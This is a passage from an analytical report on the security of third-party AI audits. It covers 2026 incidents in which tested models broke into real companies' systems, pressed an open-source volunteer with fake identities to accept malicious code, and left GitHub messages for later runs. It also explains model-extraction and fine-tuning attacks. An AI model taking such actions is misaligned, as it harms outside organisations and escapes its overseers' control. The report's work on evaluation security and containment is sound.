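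Google's case took longer to become public. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular, and stopped each time when it identified the company as real. Google confirmed this on 18 September. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who logs such incidents, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Google had decided the hacks did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had stopped and had not harmed the companies. Willison notes that Google had known since July and went public only after the newspaper contacted it.

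Adding up the developers' figures would overstate the total number of victims, because models from several developers attacked the same company.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* presents all this as one underlying issue that began with a single test scenario, and says Irregular fixed it before the first public disclosure. The scenario measured whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal from a production database. Irregular normally checks that its invented company names don't belong to anyone, but this check missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the models the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs, they targeted the real domain, which was poorly secured.

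This explanation fits the OpenAI case and the company that Claude attacked four times, but not everything Anthropic found. The three incidents in Anthropic's July report each came from a different fictional scenario, and only one involved a shared name. Irregular's claim is more plausible if the underlying issue was the open internet connection, and Irregular does trace most of the problems to its controls on internet access. But that is a bigger failure than a shared name, because it affected several scenarios and four developers' models on various occasions from January onwards.

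Irregular says a round of testing usually takes 48 to 72 hours from start to finish, during which it runs thousands of simulations on at least two models, often with different settings. That leaves little time to check the network beforehand or read the logs afterwards, which may partly explain why nobody noticed the open connection during a round. But a tight deadline can't explain why nobody found it between rounds.

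Irregular also argues that the incidents were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks by design, so an alarm for suspicious behaviour would go off constantly. This is a good explanation of why reading transcripts failed, but checking for outside connections would have been easier. If a network is supposed to be sealed, any successful connection to an outside address is a sign of trouble, whatever the model is doing with it.

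Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame Irregular. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures." Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, was more forgiving, suggesting that evaluators probably need new best practices. Mittelsteadt has the better argument here because the models used a connection that was already open, though Fredrikson may be right about future models.

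The developers share the responsibility. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the internet connections before testing, watched the logs live, or reviewed them more thoroughly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have far more security staff than Irregular, and there is no sign that any of them found the fault before late July. Each may have assumed that a company with so many prominent clients managed its network properly. IDScan's customers may have made the same assumption about IDScan.

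One advantage of sharing an evaluator was that when Anthropic found the fault, Irregular could check its other clients' tests for it. Irregular says it had notified all the relevant developers by the end of July. The public found out later. Irregular timed its own account to follow its clients' statements, which gave each developer a say in when outsiders learned of the fault.

Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its clients' systems or leaked their data. If no one did, Irregular harmed third parties without exposing the developers' secrets, and confidentiality rules don't address that kind of failure.

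### The UK institute's deliberate choice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, but it had given the models internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that ran seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, to compare the networks. AISI wanted the models to work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, who can download tools from the internet. It also had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. The models ran on virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems.

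In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond what the test permitted. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

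The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the models had already been active for up to three days. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, and the test itself was not monitored. If the model had used less conspicuous traffic, the alert might have come later.

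Even so, AISI noticed in three days what Irregular and its clients had missed for months. AISI was monitoring data leaving its machines, while the companies seem to have assumed that no data could leave theirs.

AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may push models to break rules, though some models did so even with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the models could attack and several that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

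AISI had a serious reason for allowing internet access. A criminal with a stolen or jailbroken model will be online, so a test that cuts the model off may underestimate the danger. Irregular makes the same argument. But a model that needs to download tools doesn't need access to every website. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it evidently knew how to restrict access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Willison was not surprised that models with open internet access and no filters began attacking real targets.

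AISI started the runs four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face and two days after Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July, after AISI's incident was over. If Anthropic had warned everyone testing its models earlier, AISI might have waited, or at least watched the runs more closely.

### Two rates that cannot be compared

Anthropic's first review found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, but the difference in rates doesn't measure how much more dangerous one test was than the other.

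The biggest problem is that the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. AISI counted any action on the live internet that went beyond the test, including failed attacks and registering accounts with outside services. Few of AISI's 10 runs, if any, would meet Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's count might be higher than six under AISI's definition, because its wider search ruled out only other cases that were similarly severe or worse.

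The totals also cover different kinds of runs. All of AISI's runs had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained it, and many may never have had a working connection. To calculate how often a model with open access attacks a real target, we'd need to know how many of Anthropic's runs had a working connection.

The two sets of runs also involved different models and tasks. Anthropic reviewed evaluations of many kinds, while AISI's runs all came from one exercise that was hard and sometimes misconfigured. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models.

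Even these figures are uncertain, because the runs were not independent. One model left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later models found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. With so few separate events, another 122 runs might give a very different result.

AISI could also examine its runs more closely. It scanned them automatically and had experts review all 122, while Anthropic relied on an automated search that missed a whole set of transcripts.

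Even at Anthropic's low rate, an evaluator that ran 5,000 simulations before each release could expect to break into someone's systems about once every five releases. Irregular's own figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a company that runs thousands of simulations for each of several clients will reach 10,000 quickly.

### Mistakes, permission and escape

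Only some of these cases were breakouts, though press reports have tended to describe them all that way. The Straits Times used the word in its headline about Gemini, which had gone through a connection that Irregular left open by mistake. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* is more careful and highlights AISI's statement that its models did not escape, because AISI had given them internet access. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models did escape, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them.

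These failures need different remedies. Irregular could have found its mistake by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test before each round. At AISI, the same check would have confirmed only that the setup was working as planned. AISI needed to ask whether the plan was still sensible, and then to add a list of permitted sites and a monitor that could stop a run. Neither remedy is enough against a model that can find new flaws in its container. Containing such a model requires several layers of isolation and an evaluator who assumes that one of them will fail.

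These incidents do not show that outside evaluators are more careless than developers. No outside evaluator was responsible for OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and Willison's log includes reports that models in training at OpenAI used public wikis to exchange messages and attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Bringing all testing in-house would therefore not protect the public. Using an outside evaluator does, however, add a handover at which each side can assume that the other has checked the network.

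Evaluators and developers have since tightened their rules. Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor, and won't restore it until it has a new way to contain them. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding live monitoring. Anthropic has set conditions that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access and learns of incidents. OpenAI learned of AISI's incident on 3 August, six days after AISI detected it.

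The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta, dated 7 August, questioning its containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. The letter treats these as Meta's responsibility even though the mistake was Irregular's. That seems right, since Meta chose the evaluator and supplied the model.

Irregular's complete cut-off is the safest of these measures, but it may lead evaluators to understate how dangerous a model is, because a model that can't download a common hacking tool may fail a task that it would complete for a criminal. AISI's planned finer controls should keep tests more realistic, provided that the list of permitted sites stays short. Even a permitted site can be a problem, since AISI's models used GitHub to contact strangers and one another.

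Most of the new rules are for hacking tests, which may be too narrow. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, describes three events in October 2026 that involved another company, Trajectory Labs. During an outside evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but did not obtain any private data. The evaluation tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took place two months after Irregular and AISI published their lessons. An evaluator that restricts internet access only during hacking tests would not have been prepared for it.

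## What each level of access exposes: expert assessments and extraction experiments

The incidents so far show only some of what could go wrong when auditors get privileged access. Experts have tried to identify the other risks, and researchers have tested how much of a model an outsider can recover by querying it. Their results suggest that an outsider can recover a lot from a model's answers but fairly little from the scores behind them.

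### How experts rate each kind of access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert mapped these risks in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which RUSI published in May 2026. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. Google funded the project and has a stake in how much access auditors get, because outsiders test its models. The paper nevertheless argues against blanket restrictions.

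The paper describes seven categories of risk. Model theft means getting a working copy of a model, either by stealing the weights or by training an imitation on its answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. In model manipulation, an attacker alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. A jailbreak uses carefully worded inputs to get past the safety training and leaves the model unchanged. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the audit ends.

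They then rated how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each risk. They also rated contributions to "weaponisation" (the use of a model to cause real harm), which they treat as an outcome of the other risks. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating means it makes the harm noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. They left some combinations unrated. The table counts the ratings for each kind of access.

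| Kind of access | High | Medium | Low | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's internals | 4 | 3 | 0 | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access that outlasts the audit |
| Reading the model's internals | 2 | 4 | 0 | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Training data | 2 | 3 | 1 | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 2 | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the audit |
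| Queries and outputs | 1 | 4 | 2 | Jailbreaks |
| Evaluation data and results | 1 | 3 | 2 | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connected systems | 1 | 1 | 0 | Access that outlasts the audit |
| Settings, such as system prompts | 0 | 4 | 1 | None |

The paper concludes that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, and that queries and evaluation results carry the lowest risk overall. It adds that stolen credentials and lingering access make every other kind of access more dangerous.

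The ratings support the first conclusion well and the others less so. Settings have no high ratings, so by a simple count they look safer than queries. Lingering access is unrated for three kinds of access, and stolen credentials are unrated for tools and connected systems, even though the paper lists login tokens as part of that access. The paper's general point about credentials still seems right, because anyone who steals a remote auditor's login can do whatever the auditor can.

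The ratings don't measure how much harm could follow, though they are easy to misread that way. Queries get a high rating for jailbreaks because a jailbreak is a kind of query, whether the model can design a pathogen or only write offensive text. The matrix also has no separate row for helpful-only models, so a developer who relied on the "lowest risk" label could easily underestimate the risk of a login to one.

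The authors call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples come from outside AI auditing. In one, a former Google employee was charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. In another, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private files. Their only example for the threat of access outlasting an audit is the folder that the contractor Surge AI left open, but that happened because the folder's settings were wrong, not because an expired permission still worked.

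The paper also covers only risks that people cause or make worse, not models that misbehave by themselves. The break-ins during Irregular's tests, which came to light two months later, therefore have no clear place in the matrix. The matrix is most useful as a checklist of what a developer or its auditor could lose, and much less useful for judging how dangerous a test is to everyone else.

### Working out a model's size from its scores

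Extraction experiments provide firmer evidence about some of these risks. In the best-known one, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used simple algebra to recover part of several commercial models with only the access that paying customers had.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before choosing the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. To do this, it boils the whole prompt down to a list of numbers called the hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by a fixed grid of weights, the final layer. In symbols,

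z = W × g

where g is the hidden vector, with h numbers in it, W is the final layer, and z is the list of scores, one for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. One version of LLaMA has 32,000 tokens but a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers.

Suppose a tiny model had a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Each prompt would produce five scores, but those two numbers would determine all of them. The scores for any prompt would therefore be a weighted sum of the scores for two suitably different prompts. An attacker who sent more prompts could detect this pattern and conclude that h, the length of the hidden vector, is 2.

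The attack on a real model works the same way. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and puts the resulting lists of scores side by side in a matrix Q. Since Q = W × H, where H contains the hidden vectors for all the prompts, the number of independent columns in Q (its rank) can't exceed h, and in practice it equals h. Computers round their numbers, so the extra columns are never exact mixtures of the others, and the attacker uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to measure how much each new direction adds and look for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047.

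The same calculation gives the attacker the final layer in a disguised form, W × A, where A is an unknown grid of h by h numbers. More queries can't fully remove the disguise. A model with the final layer W × A and the hidden vectors A⁻¹ × g would produce exactly the same scores, because A and A⁻¹ cancel out:

(W × A) × (A⁻¹ × g) = W × g

Researchers call this recovering the layer "up to a transformation", which is like having an accurate map without knowing its scale or which way is north.

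No commercial service showed customers all the scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities (scores adjusted so that they correspond to probabilities) of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers added a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was originally most likely. They then subtracted the bonus to work out how far each of the four original scores was from that token's score, and repeated the process with the next four tokens.

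The attack was cheap. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12, and found that their hidden vectors were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers long. Finding the length of the hidden vector cost about $200 for one version of GPT-3.5 and $800 for another. OpenAI confirmed both lengths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layers of these two models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, and chose not to do it.

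The attack recovered only the model's final layer. In the LLaMA version with 4,096 hidden numbers and about 7 billion weights, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, where the calculations are no longer a single multiplication. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The RUSI paper cites this experiment as evidence that queries can help an attacker replicate a model, but the final layer alone is not a working model.

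### What the defences achieved

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. A developer can defend against the attack by stopping customers from adding bonuses to scores. Stopping them from using bonuses and seeing log-probabilities in the same query makes the attack about ten times more expensive. A developer can also add random noise to the scores, though this makes them somewhat less useful to honest users, or pad the final layer with fake dimensions so that the model looks larger than it is.

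These defences made extraction harder but did not stop it. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker sees only the log-probability of each token the model writes. They used prompts of jumbled symbols and scripts, after which a model may write almost any token. They sampled each prompt up to a million times, kept the tokens that appeared under many of the same prompts, and ran a similar analysis on the smaller matrix of those tokens' log-probabilities.

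In tests on 32 open models, the method's estimates of the hidden vector's length were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. The study also timed how long models took to respond to long prompts, which depends partly on the number of layers. It used these times to estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, with an average error of about 50% for models with at least 3 billion weights.

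These rough estimates used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have needed. They typically took about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. An employee could reveal the same approximate figure for free. A developer would also be likely to notice an auditor's account using that many tokens.

Researchers disagree about how restricted commercial interfaces are. Ellis and colleagues write that most providers now show only one score per token. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models show the top 20 scores, and *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that 8 of 14 major vendors returned scores in practice. If ordinary customers can already see 20 scores, showing the same 20 to a vetted auditor exposes very little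 more.

However, an auditor with grey-box access may get the full list of scores, and then the public defences don't apply. The auditor would need only slightly more than h prompts to find h, the length of the hidden vector. For a model like Pythia or LLaMA, that is a few thousand queries. This leak is small, and the developer could tell the auditor that length under a confidentiality agreement. It is a weak reason to refuse access to scores, which make some tests much more precise.

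Charnock and colleagues warn that white-box access is worse, because an auditor who can see gradients might reconstruct a model's internal parameters or even its weights. The studies they cite give this limited support. According to Carlini and colleagues, one recovered a simple two-layer network, and another recovered only the last layer of a model whose other layers were already public. None of the earlier methods for reconstructing a whole network worked on large language models. The greater danger of white-box access is that someone might copy the weights directly, if the access is set up in a way that allows it.

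### Copying a model by asking it questions

A thief can make a working imitation of a model without its weights. In distillation, the thief sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The second model can acquire much of the original's skill, though it is not an exact copy.

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skill an imitator gains from different kinds of access. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school maths problems, which raised its accuracy on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. The trained model was the teacher, and the same model without the extra training was the student. They then measured how much of the 40.6-point gap the student could close.

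A student that learned from the teacher's top scores on maths questions closed 12% of the accuracy gap with the teacher, which puts its accuracy at about 9%. Another that learned from all the scores closed 56% and reached about 27%. A student that learned from the teacher's written solutions closed 96% and reached about 43%. The written solutions probably taught more because they showed every step of the teacher's reasoning, while the scores covered only text that the researchers had supplied.

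Hiding scores therefore does little to prevent copying, because ordinary text is better training material. But this experiment was easy for the imitator because the student started as an exact copy of the model the teacher was built from and had to learn only one narrow skill. Someone imitating a leading commercial model would have to start from a different model and would want to copy hundreds of skills, so we shouldn't expect them to recover 96% of its abilities.

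Copying a released model also doesn't require an auditor's login. In 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, may have used mass automated queries to OpenAI's models to build its own. Hurel and colleagues point out that the allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's ordinary interface, not a break-in.

Auditors' access is more valuable to an imitator when it includes something customers can't get. An auditor may test a model months before its release, or read its raw chains of thought, the kind of step-by-step text that worked so well in the maths experiment. An archive of audit transcripts could therefore be useful training data for a competitor, even if it contains no weights or design documents.

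Developers can make a model harder to copy by limiting how many queries an auditor sends, but a limit low enough to prevent copying might also prevent a serious audit, because auditors need many queries to find rare failures. It is probably better to let auditors run as many tests as they need and control where the transcripts go, since anyone copying the model has to take the transcripts away to train on them.

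### Why fine-tuning can remove safety training

Fine-tuning lets an auditor change how a model behaves. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and leaves much of its information about pathogens or hacking in place.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the replies in a new set of examples more likely. If those examples show the model complying with harmful requests, fine-tuning works against its refusal training, and it may start to comply with other harmful requests too. A handful of examples can be enough because the model doesn't have to relearn the dangerous material. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model from Meta, using an inexpensive method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

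Fine-tuning can also teach new skills. The creator of WormGPT, a tool sold to criminals in 2023, claimed to have made it by fine-tuning a freely available model on material about malware. An auditor who already has a helpful-only model gains little from removing refusals, but could still fine-tune it to be better at something dangerous.

Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning access gives auditors a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and that it is especially valuable when customers will be able to fine-tune the released model. They also warn that the examples used to remove a model's refusals would be useful to anyone who wanted to do the same, so an auditor has to guard them as carefully as its login.

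The danger of changing a model depends on which copy the auditor changes. The RUSI paper notes that a jailbreak ends with the session, while manipulation of a model affects everyone who uses it afterwards. That includes the public only if an attacker alters the version the public will use, which an auditor has no obvious need to touch. If the developer gives the auditor a separate copy and deletes it after the tests, a hidden trigger planted in it can't reach customers. The auditor, or someone with the auditor's login, could still misuse the altered copy before the developer deletes it.

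The usual labels are a poor guide here too. The RUSI paper also classes ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, so the kind of access it rates most dangerous begins at the middle level. A contract promising an auditor "grey-box access" could mean seeing some scores or being able to remove a model's safety training.

### From hobby hackers to states

How much protection an auditor needs also depends on who might attack it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, examined how different attackers might steal model weights. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, about how feasible each attack method would be for each kind of attacker. The resulting scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods.

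RAND divided attackers into five groups by resources and skill. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists them in ascending order as hobbyists; professional hackers who seize easy opportunities; organised criminals and insiders; routine operations by the most capable cyber organisations; and the best-funded campaigns by states. Tlaie and Farrell applied these groups to remote audits. Anyone could use a key that an evaluator accidentally posted online. A moderately skilled hacker could trick an evaluator into revealing a password, and a state might break in through software flaws nobody else knew about.

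The most capable attackers are likely to want the weights because stealing them avoids most of the cost of building a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. But the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a developer has a good chance of noticing or slowing an attempt to copy them over a network.

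Defending weights against the strongest states is extremely hard. RAND calls this level of protection Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of its five levels, and in 2026 researchers were still working out what it would require. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design for purpose-built data centres, including hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. An auditor with a few dozen staff can't build anything like this, so giving it a copy of the weights would create a second, much easier target.

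Expertise in one kind of security doesn't guarantee success in another. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote a 2024 study on protecting AI models from theft, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's web page about the study. Two years later, Irregular let models out onto the internet during its own tests and failed to keep them away from other people's computers.

An auditor may also learn secrets without copying any files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. These techniques can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The techniques can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Experts consulted for the paper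 rated human weaknesses, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference, as easy for all five groups of attackers to exploit.

Attackers could exploit the same weakness in evaluators who now work inside AI companies, because these evaluators talk to staff all day and some will later visit a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, so that each person learns only what their job requires. This conflicts with deep auditing, because an auditor who has to judge whether a developer's safety case holds together needs to see how its parts fit. A compartmentalised company would therefore have to give the auditor access to many compartments, which few other people would have.

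### What happens when there are many auditors, or one shared auditor

Even if each auditor is fairly secure, the risk adds up. Suppose that a developer uses five auditors, that each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that the breaches are independent of one another. Each auditor has a 98% chance of getting through the year safely, so the chance that at least one is breached is

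1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

Over five years, this rises to about 40%. Giving more auditors the same access may improve audits, but it also gives thieves more targets.

The 2% is invented, because nobody has enough data to estimate the real figure. If ten auditors had each worked for three years without a serious breach, that record would still be compatible with a yearly risk of almost 10% per auditor. Any undetected breaches would also be missing from the record.

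Developers that share one auditor face a different pattern of risk from developers that each have their own. In a hypothetical comparison with six developers in each group, every auditor again has a 2% chance of a breach, and a breach exposes all of that auditor's clients.

| In one year | One shared auditor | Six separate auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of developers exposed | 0.12 | 0.12 |
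| Chance that at least one is exposed | 2% | 11.4% |
| Chance that two or more are exposed | 2% | 0.6% |
| Chance that all six are exposed | 2% | About 1 in 16 billion |

The expected number of exposures is 0.12 (6 × 2%) in both cases. Breaches are less frequent when the developers share an auditor, but each one exposes all of them, whereas a breach with separate auditors hardly ever affects more than one developer.

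Which arrangement is safer depends on the harm. Separate auditors are much better if the concern is that a foreign government will obtain a whole industry's secrets at once. But a criminal who wants help with a weapon may need only one helpful-only model, so what matters there is the chance that at least one developer is exposed. That chance is 2% with a shared auditor and 11.4% with separate auditors.

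The table's assumptions are also too simple. Separate auditors may use the same cloud provider or software, so one flaw could expose them all. If the yearly chance of such a flaw were even 0.5%, the chance of losing all six at once would be at least 0.5%, rather than 1 in 16 billion. A shared auditor's risk probably isn't 2% either. It is a more attractive target because it holds more secrets, but it also has six clients to pay for better security. If that money cut its risk to 1%, the expected number of exposures would halve.

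In practice, each developer uses several auditors, and many of those auditors work for several developers. Developers therefore face some of the accumulated risk of having many auditors and some of the risk of sharing them. An honest mistake by one auditor can also affect several developers. When Irregular left its network open, the fault affected four of them, and an auditor whose test overlooks a dangerous ability could likewise overlook it in every client's model. Using separate auditors protects against missing an ability this way only if they use different methods.

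## Who pays the auditor: experiments and scandals in other audit markets

An auditor may also miss a danger because finding it would be bad for business. In most audit markets, a company chooses its own auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. The people who rely on the result, such as regulators and investors, rarely have a say in the choice. An auditor who wants more work therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if the client never asks for leniency.

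AI developers have more leverage over their auditors than most clients do, because they also decide what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers submit to evaluations voluntarily, and that an evaluator who falls out with a developer may lose access to its next model. A publicly listed company can't avoid a financial audit, and its auditor has a standard way to tell investors if it didn't get the documents it needed. AI auditors mostly lack both protections, and September's White House accord doesn't specify how independent they must be.

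Even an honest auditor can reach a reassuring conclusion if the audit's scope is narrow enough. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* by CDT, an American advocacy group. CDT warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than the public.

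### Pollution audits in Gujarat

It is usually hard to measure how much this conflict distorts audits, because nobody knows what an honest auditor would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, avoided this problem by taking the same measurements as the auditors. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

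Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, sampled the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports.

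Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.

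Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Late that year, the colleges also took readings at plants still under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this could happen.

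The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Readings just under the limit probably attract less suspicion than very low ones.

The table shows the approximate results for all pollutants together.

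| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings that the colleges found within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Someone relying on these reports would care most about how often a passing reading was false. That share was at least a third under the old system (29 out of 85) and, by the same calculation, about 8% under the reformed one.

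Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't depend on bringing in better auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were real.

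The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely ordered a closure or cut off a plant's electricity for a small violation, but it usually did one or the other when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, so plants seem to have cleaned up when an honest report would have brought a severe penalty.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the reform contributed, because they introduced most of it as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked, since an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept inventing numbers. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's government adopted the reform in January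 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

### What would carry over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same firms behaved differently under different incentives. Choosing auditors with good credentials won't be enough if the developer can still replace them. Gujarat already certified auditors, limited how long a firm could serve one client, and had harsh penalties on paper, yet auditors falsely reported nearly a third of readings as compliant.

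We shouldn't expect the same 80% improvement in AI, though. Many of Gujarat's auditors were selling cheap paperwork to clients who wanted only that. AI evaluators are mostly researchers who worry about the risks they study, and there is no evidence that any of them has invented results. They are more likely to soften a sentence or leave an awkward test out of the summary, and a reform might have a larger or smaller effect on that than it had in Gujarat.

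Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, all qualified to do the same job. AI has far fewer established auditors, and it would make no sense to choose at random between specialists in scheming and specialists in biological risks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An independent body could choose at random from the two or three teams qualified for a particular test and keep that team in place for several years. The developer could then no longer dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news, and that protection is probably more important than random selection.

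The lack of an agreed measure is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat's limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams using the same equipment should get similar readings. Nobody has a comparable unit for the risk that a model will deceive its developer. If one team finds a dangerous ability and another doesn't, the second team may just have written worse prompts. A bonus for matching another team's result could do harm by rewarding auditors who run the standard tests and ignore anything odd.

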